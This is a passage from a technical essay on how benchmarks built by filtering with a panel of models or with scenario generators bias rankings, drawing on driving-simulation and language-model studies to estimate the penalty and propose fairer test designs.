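Xu and colleagues do not estimate the penalty, but their figures allow a rough calculation. On the kept scenarios, the collision rates were 78.0% for DDPG, 82.9% for SAC, 78.3% for TD3 and 60.3% for PPO, which add up to an average of 3.0 collisions per scenario. The histogram of kept scenarios has one bar each for two, three and four collisions. In descending order, the bar heights are 1,086, 653 and 613, and the average is near 3.0 only if the 1,086 scenarios are the ones with three collisions. Either 613 or 653 scenarios therefore had exactly two, and each of those would have been dropped if either of the colliding systems had avoided a collision.

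The average voter collided in half of these, so its own vote kept a little over 300 scenarios in the test. Without them, its collision rate would be about 71% instead of 75%. An equally good outsider would probably have a collision rate slightly below 71% on the full set, because the set includes those 300 scenarios, in which only two of the four voters collided. The penalty for being a voter is therefore probably at least 4 percentage points.

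The surrogate offers a weak check on this estimate. It comes from a second training run of the same SAC algorithm used on the panel, but it had no vote. It collided in 79% of the kept scenarios, about 3.5 percentage points less than the SAC agent that voted. Two training runs can easily differ by that much for other reasons. However, some generators had optimised their scenarios against the surrogate, which should have raised its collision rate.

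A 4-point penalty would not overturn PPO's lead of almost 18 points over the next voter. DDPG, TD3 and SAC are within 5 points of one another, so their order could depend on whose votes were decisive. The penalty is larger for a system whose failures differ from the others'.

The larger risk is in comparing voters with systems that had no vote. Xu and colleagues note that the systems with the basic four inputs had the highest collision rates, and that those with a bird's-eye view of the road had the lowest. All the systems with basic inputs were voters, and none of the others were. The groups also contain different algorithms. SAC and PPO are the only two that appear with every type of input, and their average collision rates are:

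| Inputs | Had a vote | Average collision rate of SAC and PPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic four | Yes | 71.6 |
| Basic four and directions | No | 70.8 |
| Basic four and camera | No | 71.5 |
| Basic four and bird's-eye view | No | 59.9 |

After this adjustment, the basic systems are level with two of the other groups, and a correction of 4 points would put them ahead. These results are not good evidence that directions or camera images made the cars safer. The bird's-eye view still leads by almost 12 points, which is probably too large to be due to the votes, although nearly all of that lead comes from PPO.

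*SafeBench* also reports a trade-off between ordinary and dangerous driving. Among the four voters, SAC had the best overall score in ordinary scenes, 0.833, and the worst in the selected scenarios, 0.497. SAC was a voter and a near copy of the surrogate, so some decline is to be expected even if it handles danger as well as the others. But the versions of SAC with a camera or a bird's-eye view were not voters, and they also beat PPO in ordinary scenes and lost to it in dangerous ones. Those versions are still related to the surrogate, and SAC may also be a riskier driver, since the SAC voter completed its routes faster than the other three. With directions as input, SAC did better than PPO in both kinds of scene, so the trade-off does not always hold.

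### How the penalty changes with the panel

Language benchmarks provide better measurements because their maintainers often publish every model's result on every question. Li used such records for BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on academic subjects. Both have harder successors made with panel filters. BigCodeBench-Hard keeps tasks that fewer than half of a panel of models solve and that meet other criteria. MMLU-Pro excludes questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly.

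Li drew 100 random panels of each size and applied these rules. The penalty was the difference between a member's score when an outsider replaced it and its score when an outsider replaced another member. Replacing one member in both cases helps separate the effect of the scored member's own vote from the effect of changing the panel.

With 8 voters, the penalty was 4.07 points on BigCodeBench and 6.48 points on MMLU. It fell to 0.39 points on BigCodeBench with 96 voters and to 1.03 points on MMLU with 64. With only 4 voters, the panel size in *SafeBench*, it was about 10 points on MMLU. All of these penalties are far below the 27 points in the example with independent failures, as one would expect if models tend to fail the same questions.

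The penalty falls as the panel grows because a single vote is less likely to be decisive. With n voters, the number of failures among the others can take n different values, and only one of them makes the remaining vote decisive. Since questions range from very easy to very hard, the share of questions at any one value is roughly proportional to 1/n. BigCodeBench followed this pattern closely, with the penalty multiplied by the panel size staying between 32 and 38 from 4 voters to 96. On MMLU the same product rose from 39 to 66, so the penalty fell more slowly.

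The effect of having related models on a panel persists as the panel grows. Large random panels contain more models from the same line, such as Llama or Qwen, which share a name and usually an origin. On MMLU with 64 voters, the penalty was about 1.7 points when Li replaced a member together with its relatives, compared with 1.0 when Li replaced the member alone.

Running the voters again after the filter removes part of the penalty. BigCodeBench presents each task in two formats, one with a detailed description inside the code and one with a shorter instruction. Li had panels vote using their results on the first format, then scored their members on the second. With 8 voters, the penalty fell from 4.05 points to 1.24, and it also fell to about a third at other panel sizes. So roughly two-thirds of the penalty came from the particular answers the models gave in the vote, and a third from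 weaknesses that persisted when the wording changed. A driving simulator may reproduce a run almost exactly, and a second run in the same scenario would then remove much less of the penalty.

The effect also extends to models that never voted. Li compared panels of eight that had four members from one line with panels that had only one, matching them as closely as possible on how many tasks their members solved. That line's non-voting models scored 0.66 points lower (95% interval 0.51 to 0.80) on the tasks chosen by the concentrated panel, relative to similar models from other lines. The effect is real but small, and Li detected it in six of the seven lines tested.

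These experiments used random panels of models, but benchmark builders choose their panels and may well pick the strongest models available, which are also the ones people most want to see ranked.

### When the ranking changes

A strict filter removes the items on which good systems do well. This narrows the gaps between systems' scores, so a penalty of even a few points can change their ranking.

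Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied how this kind of filtering affects rankings five years before Li. They used AFLite, which filters questions with one model at a time. They first trained the model on a small part of the training data. They then fed its internal representations of the questions to many simple classifiers and removed the questions that a large enough share of the classifiers answered correctly. They repeated this process until few questions were left to remove.

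They did this with 18 models on four tasks. Two ask whether one sentence follows from another, and two are multiple-choice tests of common sense. They then ranked fully trained versions of all 18 models on every filtered set. They had not used these versions for the filtering, but each version shared its pretrained base with a model they had used.

Stronger filter models produced harder test sets, and the ranking depended on which model did the filtering. A model never rose in the ranking when the filter used its own base model. The weakest models were already at the bottom and could not fall, but most of the others dropped several places. Li's identity did not guarantee this result, because Phang and colleagues filtered with one training run of the model and ranked another.

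Phang and colleagues offer two explanations for the unstable rankings. Adversarial filtering may produce test sets that are unreliable for comparing models, or the remaining questions may be so hard that most models are close to guessing, which would make their order largely noise. On one of the sentence tasks, most models score between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, all of them score between about 35% and 45%, where guessing would give a third. With scores this close together, a few lucky answers can move a model several places.

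Noise is a good explanation for the rank changes among unrelated models, but not for those among models tested on sets filtered with their own base model. Chance should have raised several of these models, because a model in the lower half of a ranking has more room to rise than to fall, but none rose. Noise is also a less convincing explanation for the two common-sense tests, where most models stayed well above chance and the order still varied with the filter.

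A second experiment by Phang and colleagues used ANLI, a set of questions about whether a statement follows from a passage. Human writers composed the questions to defeat a particular model, which in the second and third rounds was RoBERTa-Large. Most other models scored at chance on the questions from those rounds, but RoBERTa-Large scored markedly below chance, which is hard to attribute to guessing. The evidence is limited because only two of the models tested had served as targets for the writers.

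Li's analysis of MMLU-Pro supports both readings, for different groups of models. Li ranked models on the MMLU questions that MMLU-Pro retained and on all the MMLU questions, then counted the pairs of models whose order changed. The first row below covers the five of the eight panel models that have records, and 70 systems not derived from any panel model. The second row covers only the models from the first row that scored at least 30% on the retained questions, where guessing gives 25%.

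| Systems compared | Pairs | Pairs that changed order | Expected from random subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel models and unrelated systems | 2,775 | 261 | 16–39 |
| The same, without those near chance | 595 | 7 | 1–8 |

Almost all the excess disappears when the systems near chance are left out, as we would expect if it were noise. Li could not establish a reversal in any of the 2,775 pairs after adjusting the intervals for the number of comparisons.

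The result was different when Li added 79 systems derived from the panel's models. Of 11,781 pairs, 36 then showed established reversals, and in every one the system that fell behind was a descendant of Llama-2-7b or Llama-2-13b. Llama-2 models had cast four of the eight votes. Random subsets of questions matched on subject, estimated difficulty and the position of the correct answer did not reproduce the effect. Of 770 pairs of a Llama-2-7b descendant and an unrelated system, 315 changed order on the retained questions, compared with 34 to 44 on the matched subsets.

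The five panel models did 1.68 points worse on the retained questions than unrelated systems of similar overall accuracy. Individual results ranged from 5.36 points worse for Llama-2-13b to 1.06 points better for Yi-6B. A model can do better because the archived results are not the ones used in the filtering vote. It is also uncertain how much of the difference comes from the panel, because MMLU-Pro's builders reviewed the remaining questions after the filter, and the published set does not show which questions each step removed.

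On BigCodeBench-Hard, the filter did not clearly change the ranking. Of 11,628 pairs of models, 935 had a different order on the 148 kept tasks than on the full benchmark, which is within the range of 615 to 975 for random subsets of the same size. Li found no established reversals there, nor in two subsets of the programming benchmark SWE-bench. The SWE-bench subsets are useful as a contrast but provide little evidence about panel filters, since a fixed rule produced one and human reviewers produced the other.

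These results suggest that panel filters seldom reverse the order of unrelated systems that score well above chance. A reversal is more likely if one system, or systems related to it, had many of the panel's votes, or if the filter pushed all the scores close to the floor. The equivalent in driving tests is that all the systems collide in nearly every scenario.

### Leaving the builders out of the ranking

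Testers can avoid the voter's penalty by selecting items with one group of systems and ranking a different group, so that no ranked system has a vote. Phang and colleagues similarly recommend against measuring the difficulty of an adversarial test with the models that helped to make it. For *SafeBench*, this would mean ranking only the seven versions with richer inputs. Those versions would still closely resemble the voters, since they use the same learning methods and differ mainly in their inputs.

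*Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) used separate groups of models for filtering and evaluation from the start. Its benchmark measures how often language models comply with harmful requests. The researchers filtered the prompts with a panel of four small models, and in the version described here they kept the 500 prompts that the most panel members failed. They then evaluated other models, some of them larger or newer relatives of the panel members.

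To check for bias against relatives, they removed one family from the panel, rebuilt the benchmark and tested two relatives of that family again:

| Family removed | Model tested | Failure rate before (%) | Failure rate after (%) | Rank before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Llama 3.1 70B | 93.8 | 93.6 | 6th, 6th |
| Llama | Llama 3 8B RR | 7.0 | 5.6 | 1st, 1st |
| Gemma | Gemma 2 27B | 90.2 | 88.6 | 5th, 4th |
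| Gemma | Gemma 3 12B | 97.4 | 96.8 | 8th, 8th |

Zhang and colleagues conclude there is no evidence of significant bias. All four rates did fall, as they would if having relatives on the panel put a model at a disadvantage, and the average fall of about 1 point is similar to the 0.66 points that Li measured. But with 500 prompts, changes this small could easily be due to chance. Zhang's team also found that smaller panels generally produce less effective benchmarks, so the rates might have fallen for unrelated models too. Running the same check on an unrelated model would show how much of the fall was specific to the family.

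Removing a family from the panel barely changed the ranking of the ten evaluated models. The rank correlation with the original benchmark was between 0.87 and 0.91, so two or three of the 45 pairs changed order. Rebuilding the benchmark with new prompts changed the order of four pairs. The choice of family on the panel therefore affected the ranking no more than the ordinary variation between two versions of the same test.

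von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOBAXBUILDER*, added a control group of models that had helped to build neither of two benchmarks. Their pipeline uses language models to write programming tasks, together with tests of whether the resulting code works and is secure. GPT-5 directed the construction of the first benchmark, and four models, including GPT-5, supplied trial solutions. The researchers then built a second benchmark of 40 tasks with four entirely different models, and evaluated both groups and six other models on both benchmarks.

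With a control group, a tester can separate quality from difficulty even when comparing only two systems, which was impossible in Section 2. A neutral system N, to which neither set is fitted, provides the missing measurement. In the notation used earlier, N's failure rates on the two sets differ by

F(A, N) − F(B, N) = d(A) − d(B),

because N's own weakness cancels. The extra failures that A shows on its own set are then

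i(A, A) = [F(A, A) − F(B, A)] − [F(A, N) − F(B, N)],

provided that the set built with B is not fitted to A. Suppose that neutral systems fail 5 points more often on A's set than on B's, and that A fails 12 points more often. A's set is then 5 points harder for everyone, and the other 7 points come from its fit to A.

Von Arx and colleagues made this adjustment by fitting a straight line to the scores of the six neutral models. Neither group of builders deviated systematically from that line. The rank correlation between the benchmarks was 0.93 for working code and 0.91 for code that was both working and secure.

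The result is encouraging, but it does not show that panel filters are harmless. This pipeline does not use its builders' failures to decide which tasks to keep, and any bias might favour the builders, for example because the tests suit their style of programming. The six control models (two Claude models, two Qwen models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also come from families that each had a member among the builders. If the tests were biased for or against whole families, the control models' scores would shift along with the builders' scores, and the comparison would miss part of the bias.

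Using separate groups does not fix faulty test items. Phang and colleagues found that stronger filter models left more questions on which human annotators had disagreed about the answer. If the official answer is wrong, a good system will be marked wrong for answering correctly, and a panel of other good systems will keep the question because they fail it too. In the same way, a panel of driving systems will keep a test scenario in which no driver could have avoided the collision.

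If a tester leaves out the systems used to select the items, those systems also get no score. To rank every system, a tester can split the systems into two halves and score each half on items selected with the other. Systems should be compared only with others in their half, so that both systems in a pair face the same items. Zheng and Yang (2026) used this design on five language benchmarks in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, splitting the models by owner so that no owner's models helped to choose the items used to score them.

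Their filter had a different purpose from the others in this section. After adjusting for general ability, the researchers kept the half of each benchmark on which model families differed least, while preserving the mix of topics and difficulty. The overall rankings barely changed, with rank correlations between 0.90 and 0.95. But on four of the five benchmarks, the filter reversed the order of 31% to 47% of the pairs of models from different families that had been within one percentage point of each other. Random selections of the same size and mix typically reversed 11% to 25% of such pairs. On the fifth benchmark, WinoGrande, the filter reversed no more pairs than random selection did.

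No model in these comparisons had voted on its own test, so the voter's penalty cannot explain the reversals. No family gained consistently across the benchmarks, either. The order of two nearly equal systems can depend on which valid items a tester happens to choose, and Zheng and Yang recommend that anyone reporting a lead of less than one point also show that it holds with a different choice of items.

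## Driving policies tested against several scenario generators

The *AdvSim* experiment used one search method against four driving systems. More recent studies run each of several trained driving policies in closed loop against each of several scenario generators, which are programs that turn a recorded traffic scene into a dangerous one. The resulting table resembles a transfer matrix, with generators in place of source systems. It can show whether a ranking depends on one kind of attack. This design also introduces a new bias, because researchers often train the policies with the same generators they later use to test them.

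### Policies tested on the generator they trained with

*Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* introduced a generator called SAGE in September 2025. SAGE starts from DenseTNT, a model trained on human driving that proposes likely paths for a vehicle, and fine-tunes two copies of it. One copy learns to favour paths that cause collisions and the other to favour paths that look like normal driving. If θ_adv and θ_real are the parameters of the two copies, the generator uses the mixture

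θ(λ) = (1 − λ)θ_real + λθ_adv.

A tester can therefore make the traffic more or less aggressive by changing λ, without training anything again.

The researchers trained four driving policies with TD3, a reinforcement learning algorithm, on 300 recorded scenes in the MetaDrive simulator, and kept 70 scenes for testing. One policy trained with only replayed traffic. The other three trained against adversaries from SAGE, CAT or a hand-written rule. CAT, a generator from 2023, picks the candidate path from DenseTNT that is most likely to lead to a collision with the tested car. The rule bends a nearby car's path into the tested car's route. The table gives the percentage of test runs that ended in a collision.

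| Policy trained with | Replayed traffic | SAGE scenarios | CAT scenarios | Rule scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 16 | **31** | 30.7 | 33.4 |
| CAT | 18 | 37 | **29.8** | 38.9 |
| Rule | 13 | 33 | 34.8 | **29.3** |
| Replayed traffic only | 23 | 44 | 45.4 | 46.1 |

Each of the three adversarially trained policies has its lowest collision rate, shown in bold, on scenarios from its own generator. The CAT and rule policies show the pattern most clearly. The CAT policy collides 5.0 points less often than the rule policy on CAT scenarios, but 9.6 points more often on rule scenarios. If familiarity made no difference, the gap between them would be the same on both sets. Instead it changes by 14.6 points, and half of that, 7.3 points, is the average advantage of being tested on one's own generator rather than the other policy's. Differences in policy quality and scenario difficulty cancel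 out of this figure.

The interaction term i(s, t) from Section 1 can therefore be positive or negative. A system fails more often on scenarios that were optimised against it, and less often on scenarios from a generator it has trained against.

These estimates are rough. The published spreads around the rates on CAT and rule scenarios are 3 to 5 points, and one scene out of 70 changes a rate by 1.4 points. The CAT policy's lead over the SAGE policy on CAT scenarios is smaller than that.

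The SAGE policy does about as well on the other generators' scenarios as on SAGE's own. The researchers credit their training schedule, in which attacks start mild and rare, then become harsher and more frequent. But CAT and SAGE are built on the same pretrained DenseTNT model, so CAT's attacks may not have been entirely new to the SAGE policy.

Slow driving is another reason collision rates make the rule policy look better than it is. On SAGE scenarios, its average speed was a third lower than the SAGE policy's, and it completed 50% of its route on average, compared with 69% for the SAGE policy. It had the fewest collisions in replayed traffic too, and again covered less of the route than any other policy.

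In the main tests in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026), the tested policy also drives every other moving car, so it is as familiar as possible with how those cars behave.

### A larger cross-test with a weaker pattern

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (March 2026) describes ADV-0, a method that trains the driving policy and its adversary together. The adversary proposes several paths for another vehicle, estimates how well the tested car would do against each, and learns to prefer the more harmful ones. In a reduced version, the adversary still picks harmful paths but does not learn.

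The researchers trained the policies on 400 scenes and tested them on 100 others, in the same simulator as before. They repeated the experiment with six reinforcement learning algorithms and five random seeds for each. SAGE served only as a test, because its schedule of increasing difficulty would have made it a different kind of training method. These are the crash rates in percent, averaged over the six algorithms:

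| Policy trained with | Replayed traffic | ADV-0 | CAT | SAGE | Rule | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-0 | 15.9 | 28.9 | 27.1 | 26.3 | 21.7 | 24.0 |
| ADV-0, reduced | 16.7 | 31.7 | 29.9 | 27.0 | 23.9 | 25.8 |
| CAT | 18.3 | 33.2 | 31.3 | 30.7 | 26.1 | 27.9 |
| Rule | 20.1 | 33.1 | 31.1 | 31.2 | 27.9 | 28.7 |
| Replayed traffic only | 20.9 | 37.4 | 36.8 | 33.9 | 31.0 | 32.0 |

The averages give little support for the paper's comment that the rival methods often perform well against their own attacks and get worse against unfamiliar ones. The CAT policy does no better than the rule policy on CAT scenarios, and the rule policy does worse than the CAT policy on rule scenarios. The calculation that gave an advantage of 7.3 points in the earlier experiment gives a disadvantage of 1.0 point here. It gives an advantage for two of the six algorithms and a disadvantage for the other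 four, including one of about 4.6 points for TD3, the algorithm used in the earlier experiment.

A difference in training may explain the discrepancy. In the ADV-0 experiment, all the adversarially trained policies faced attacks that grew more frequent and intense on the same schedule, which may have kept them from specialising. The earlier result may also be partly due to chance, since it comes from fewer scenes and one algorithm. Familiarity with a generator can apparently improve a policy's results by several points or not at all, and a tester has to measure the effect to know which.

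### The same generator, a different scenario for each policy

Policies in a column headed "CAT" did not necessarily face the same scenarios, because these generators need to know where the tested car is going before they can get in its way. ADV-0 used a two-stage procedure to compare generators. The researchers first let the tested policy drive through the original scene with replayed traffic and recorded its path. The generator used that path to plan an attack by one other vehicle. The researchers then reset the scene and ran the policy again with the attacking vehicle on its planned path.

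Two policies that drive differently in the first stage therefore face different attacks in the second. Each policy is the source system for its own test, as on the diagonal of the *AdvSim* matrix. Although the policies don't face the same set of hard cases, the attacker uses the same method and the same number of candidate paths for each, so the test is suited to comparing worst cases under a stated attacker.

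The attacker also follows a fixed plan, so the test partly measures how closely a policy repeats its first run. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* used the same two-stage procedure to compare generators, and one of the tested drivers replayed the human driver's recorded path. CAT hit that driver in 95% of scenes, but CAT's success rate against three drivers that could react was between 18% and 43%. Some of that reduction comes from skilful avoidance, but a car can also escape because it happens to drive differently the second time.

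The same generator also does not always find the most harmful attack. The ADV-0 adversary estimates harm from a policy's recent recorded paths, without simulating how the car would respond. The researchers checked these estimates by simulating 12,800 attacks on policies that could react. The attack the adversary ranked first was the most harmful of 32 candidates in 61% of cases. If the estimates are more accurate for a predictable car than for an erratic one, the predictable car faces a stronger attacker, even with the same generator and settings.

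### Equal attack intensity

Some generators have a numerical setting for attack strength, and fixing it seems to give each policy an equally difficult test. *Evaluation as Evolution* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, April 2026) did this with three policies: a rule-based lane-following planner, the Intelligent Driver Model, and the partly learned policy BITS.

Their generator is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and turns it into vehicle paths over many small steps. At each step it adds a correction

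u = −g²(∇V_feas + η M ∇V_adv).

The first term in the brackets keeps the traffic physically possible and within the rules. The second pushes selected vehicles towards a collision, and M sets this push to zero for all the others. The intensity η multiplies the push, and g is a scale factor that depends on the step. With η fixed at 2.0, the results were:

| Policy | Collision rate (%) | Time-to-collision cost | Relative speed at impact (m/s) |
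|---|---|---|---|
| Lane-following planner | 51.4 | 0.153 | 2.1 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 51.4 | 0.213 | 2.2 |
| BITS | 25.7 | 0.156 | 19.7 |

The first two policies collide equally often, but the Intelligent Driver Model's time-to-collision cost is 39% higher, so it was in more danger along the way. BITS collides half as often, but at about nine times the speed. Guo and colleagues conclude that BITS is more robust but has more severe crashes.

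That conclusion requires the three tests to be equally hard, and using the same η does not ensure this. η is only a multiplier on the push, which also depends on where the vehicles are. The generator also chooses the attacking vehicles by running the tested policy in ordinary simulated traffic and looking for groups of vehicles at risk of colliding. A policy that keeps its distance may therefore face different attackers from one that drives close to others.

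The collision rate depends heavily on which vehicles the generator chooses as attackers. In a separate experiment, Guo's team held the amount of control fixed and changed only how the generator selected those vehicles. The collision rate was 28.6% with random selection and 53.6% with the full selection method, a difference about as large as the one between BITS and the other two policies.

In the notation of Section 1, a comparison in which each policy faces attacks built against it gives

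F(A, A) − F(B, B) = [w(A) − w(B)] + [d(A) − d(B)] + [i(A, A) − i(B, B)].

The difference measures quality alone only if equal intensity makes the last two brackets zero. A tester could check the difficulty term with a neutral system, as in Section 3, by running an unrelated fourth policy on the scenarios saved for each of the three policies. Saved scenarios are weaker against any car that drives differently, so this check works best if the fourth policy resembles none of the other three.

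The sample is also small. All but one of the collision figures published for the three policies are multiples of 1/35, which suggests as few as 35 runs per policy. If so, BITS collided in 9 runs and each of the others in 18, and BITS's average impact speed comes from only 9 collisions.

SAGE's adjustable intensity setting provides further evidence that the same increase in intensity affects drivers differently. Raising the setting from 0 to 0.5 increased the collision rate of a policy trained with reinforcement learning by 2.5 percentage points and that of the Intelligent Driver Model by 7.1. From 0.5 to 1, the increases were 14.8 and 12.5 points. The gap between the two grew from 2.7 points to 7.3, then shrank to 5.1. Plotting each policy's failure rate across the whole range would show these changes, which a comparison at one setting would miss.

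### How the set of generators determines the average

Researchers usually summarise a cross-test by averaging over the generators, which gives each one equal weight. If F(g, A) is policy A's failure rate against generator g and w_g is the weight on that generator, with weights adding up to 1, the difference between two policies is

Σ w_g [F(g, A) − F(g, B)].

If A fails less often than B against every generator, A ranks ahead whatever weights the generators are given. If A fails less often against some generators but more often against others, some weights will put A ahead and others will put B ahead.

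The SAGE experiment happens to include an exact tie. Averaged over CAT and rule scenarios, the SAGE policy and the rule policy both collide in 32.05% of runs. Adding a second copy of either generator breaks the tie:

| Scenario sets in the average | SAGE policy | CAT policy | Rule policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAT and rule, once each | 32.05 | 34.35 | 32.05 |
| CAT twice, rule once | 31.6 | 32.8 | 33.0 |
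| CAT once, rule twice | 32.5 | 35.9 | 31.1 |

The copy contains no new information, yet it decides which policy comes first. With CAT counted twice, the rule policy even falls to third.

Including closely related generators in an average has much the same effect as counting one generator twice. In the ADV-0 cross-test, the ADV-0, CAT and SAGE generators all use DenseTNT and together make up three-fifths of the average. The ADV-0 column appears to come from the reduced version of the generator, which selects from the same pretrained model's paths as CAT does. For four of the five policies, crash rates in that column are 1.8 to 2.0 points higher than in the CAT column, so it adds little information about their relative quality.

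The choice of generators affects the ranking even when none of the policies has trained on any of them. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* reports collision rates for three such policies against seven generators. One is an expert, a rule-based driver that knows the exact positions of nearby vehicles, and another is a learned policy trained only on ordinary recorded scenes.

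| Generator | Expert | Learned policy | Intelligent Driver Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 24.2 | 65.6 | 60.5 |
| CAT | 18.2 | 30.3 | 43.5 |
| KING | 16.4 | 19.1 | 16.5 |
| AdvTrajOpt | 19.0 | 19.4 | 20.4 |
| SEAL | 19.5 | 31.4 | 33.7 |
| GOOSE | 5.1 | 12.5 | 16.4 |
| SAGE, full intensity | 19.8 | 28.4 | 33.5 |
| Average | 17.5 | 29.5 | 32.1 |

The expert has the lowest rate in every row, though only just against KING, so it ranks first under any weighting of the generators. The order of the other two policies depends on the generator. The learned policy does better against five of them, and the Intelligent Driver Model does better against KING and the rule. On average the learned policy leads by 2.5 points, but without CAT the lead falls to 0.8 points. Of the 35 possible sets of three generators, 6 would have put the Intelligent Driver Model ahead of the learned policy.

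The ranking under a given generator also varies between studies. ADV-0 tested the Intelligent Driver Model and a learned policy against the same seven generators. Under four of them (the rule, KING, AdvTrajOpt and SEAL), the ranking was the reverse of the one in the table. Its learned policy was trained with a different algorithm, PPO, so the two studies did not compare exactly the same pair. Neither set of results supports a general conclusion about learned policies.

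### Designing a sound cross-test

A sound cross-test needs at least one generator that none of the compared policies trained with, and preferably several that do not share a base model. In the ADV-0 experiment, SAGE is the only adversarial generator that none of the policies trained with. The five policies rank in the same order on its scenarios as on the overall average. This is reassuring, but SAGE is related to CAT and ADV-0, so it may still put the rule policy at a disadvantage.

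All the policies should start from the same scenes with the same random seeds, so that none of them gets easier traffic by chance. The scenes should also be new to every policy. When Guo's team fine-tuned the lane-following planner on generated attacks, its collision rate at intensity 1.0 fell by 100% on the scenes used for tuning, but by only 30% to 37.5% on separate scenes. Both sets of attacks came from the generator used for tuning, so new scenes do not remove the advantage of having trained against that generator.

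Testers should state whether the generator creates new attacks for each policy or every policy faces the same stored attacks. If the attacks are stored, testers can optimise them against the recorded path of a driver outside the comparison, so that they are not tailored to any ranked policy. Using such a driver does not establish whether the resulting collisions were avoidable.

Difficult recorded scenes can provide an additional test without a generator. The ADV-0 paper searched another 500 held-out recordings for near-collisions, hard braking and unusual movements. In traffic that could react, the ADV-0 policy had a near miss in 63% of runs and the policy trained on replayed traffic in 90%, which agrees with the cross-test. The CAT and rule policies ranked differently depending on the measure. The rule policy had fewer near misses, 74% against 83%, but spent slightly more of its time in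 situations where only very hard braking would have prevented a crash. Near misses exclude actual collisions, so a low rate does not always mean safer driving.

Finally, the results for each generator should appear beside the average, because they show whether different weights would change the ranking. ADV-0 tested two planners, PlanTF and SMART, before fine-tuning, when both had learned only from human driving and neither had the advantage of having trained against a generator. PlanTF crashed less often in all five environments, by 3.2 to 4.8 points, so no weighting of the five could put SMART ahead. The five results are not independent, however, because the same trained planners drove through altered versions of the same 100 scenes.

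## Counting only collisions the tested car could have avoided

Most of the comparisons of driving policies in Section 4 counted every collision against the tested car. A strong enough adversary can hit any car, however well that car drives, so a raw collision count partly measures the adversary's strength. *DynnPC* (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier study in which an automatic tool produced 1,109 violations in 240 hours. Manual diagnosis showed that the other vehicles had caused all of them.

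Lu and colleagues saw much the same when they ran five testing tools for 12 hours each against Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. The last tool in the table is their own, which they first called AdvFuzz. It chooses its vehicles' manoeuvres during the run, in response to what the tested car is doing. Most of the violations are collisions, but others include crossing a solid line or failing to reach the destination.

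| Tool | Violations | Tested car at fault | Share at fault (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random traffic | 92 | 5 | 5 |
| NSGAII-DT | 211 | 13 | 6 |
| AV-Fuzzer | 260 | 37 | 14 |
| AutoFuzz | 163 | 28 | 17 |
| AdvFuzz | 540 | 470 | 87 |

If U is the share of scenarios that no driver could get through, and V is a car's failure rate on the rest, its raw failure rate is

F = U + (1 − U)V.

Suppose a collision is unavoidable in 40% of scenarios (U = 40%), and car A fails 10% of the avoidable scenarios while car B fails 20%. Their raw collision rates are 46% and 52%, so B looks only slightly worse although it fails twice as many of the avoidable scenarios. If the adversary reacts to each car, U may also differ between A and B, and the raw rates could rank them in the wrong order.

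A tester can remove the impossible tests by searching for a path that would have avoided the collision, assigning fault by a traffic rule, or putting a reference driver in the tested car's place.

### Searching for a way out

*Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2022) describes STRIVE, a scenario generator that checks whether the tested car could have avoided each collision. STRIVE first changes the paths of the surrounding vehicles until one of them hits the tested car, using a learned traffic model to keep the motion plausible. It then keeps those vehicles close to their new paths and searches for a path on which the tested car avoids the collision. If this search finds none, the researchers discard the scenario.

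STRIVE made a rule-based planner collide in 27.4% of scenes, up from 1.2% in the same scenes before the attack. The second search found a way for the planner to avoid 86.8% of those collisions. For a car that replayed a human driver's recorded path, it found a way to avoid 82.4% of the collisions.

A successful search proves that an escape existed, but not that a driver could have found it. The search uses every vehicle's position several seconds ahead, so it can find escapes in which the car starts moving away before there is any sign of an attack. If the search fails, the collision may still have been avoidable, because the optimiser may have missed a solution.

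### Assigning fault by a rule

Lu and colleagues used a rule based on the Uniform Vehicle Code, a model traffic law, to decide who was at fault in AdvFuzz's collisions. In a rear-end collision, the vehicle behind is generally responsible. A vehicle that hits another while changing lanes is responsible, but if it is hit from behind after completing the lane change, the vehicle behind is responsible.

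Legal fault differs from avoidability. In one published example, another vehicle completes a lane change a short distance ahead of the tested car, which fails to brake in time. Under the rule, the tested car is at fault even if no car could have stopped in the gap. The rule can also excuse a car for a collision that was someone else's fault but a careful driver would have foreseen.

The rule also makes mistakes. Two of the researchers checked 268 violations by hand and agreed with it on 92%, but they disagreed with it on about a quarter of the collisions it attributed to the other vehicle. The researchers judged fault entirely by hand for the other four tools in the table, so the comparison with AdvFuzz mixes two methods.

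The count would still depend on the adversary even with a perfect fault rule. AdvFuzz has a distance setting, and a larger value gives the tested car more room to react. Lu and colleagues tried three values against the same version of Apollo on the same road. The last column is calculated from their counts.

| Distance setting (m) | Scenarios | Tested car at fault | At fault, % of violations | At fault, % of scenarios |
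|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 708 | 470 | 87 | 66 |
| 30 | 699 | 358 | 89 | 51 |
| 40 | 546 | 129 | 90 | 24 |

Apollo's at-fault failure rate falls from 66% to 24% without any change to Apollo, while the share of violations for which it is at fault rises slightly. That share describes the kind of collision a tool produces, so it cannot be used as a failure rate when comparing cars.

### Replacing the car with a reference driver

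A reference driver is a model of how a competent person would respond in the same situation. If the tested car crashes and the reference driver does not, the tester attributes the collision to the car. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, uses a "careful and competent" driver as its standard. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, uses NIEON, a model of an unimpaired human whose eyes are always on the conflict.

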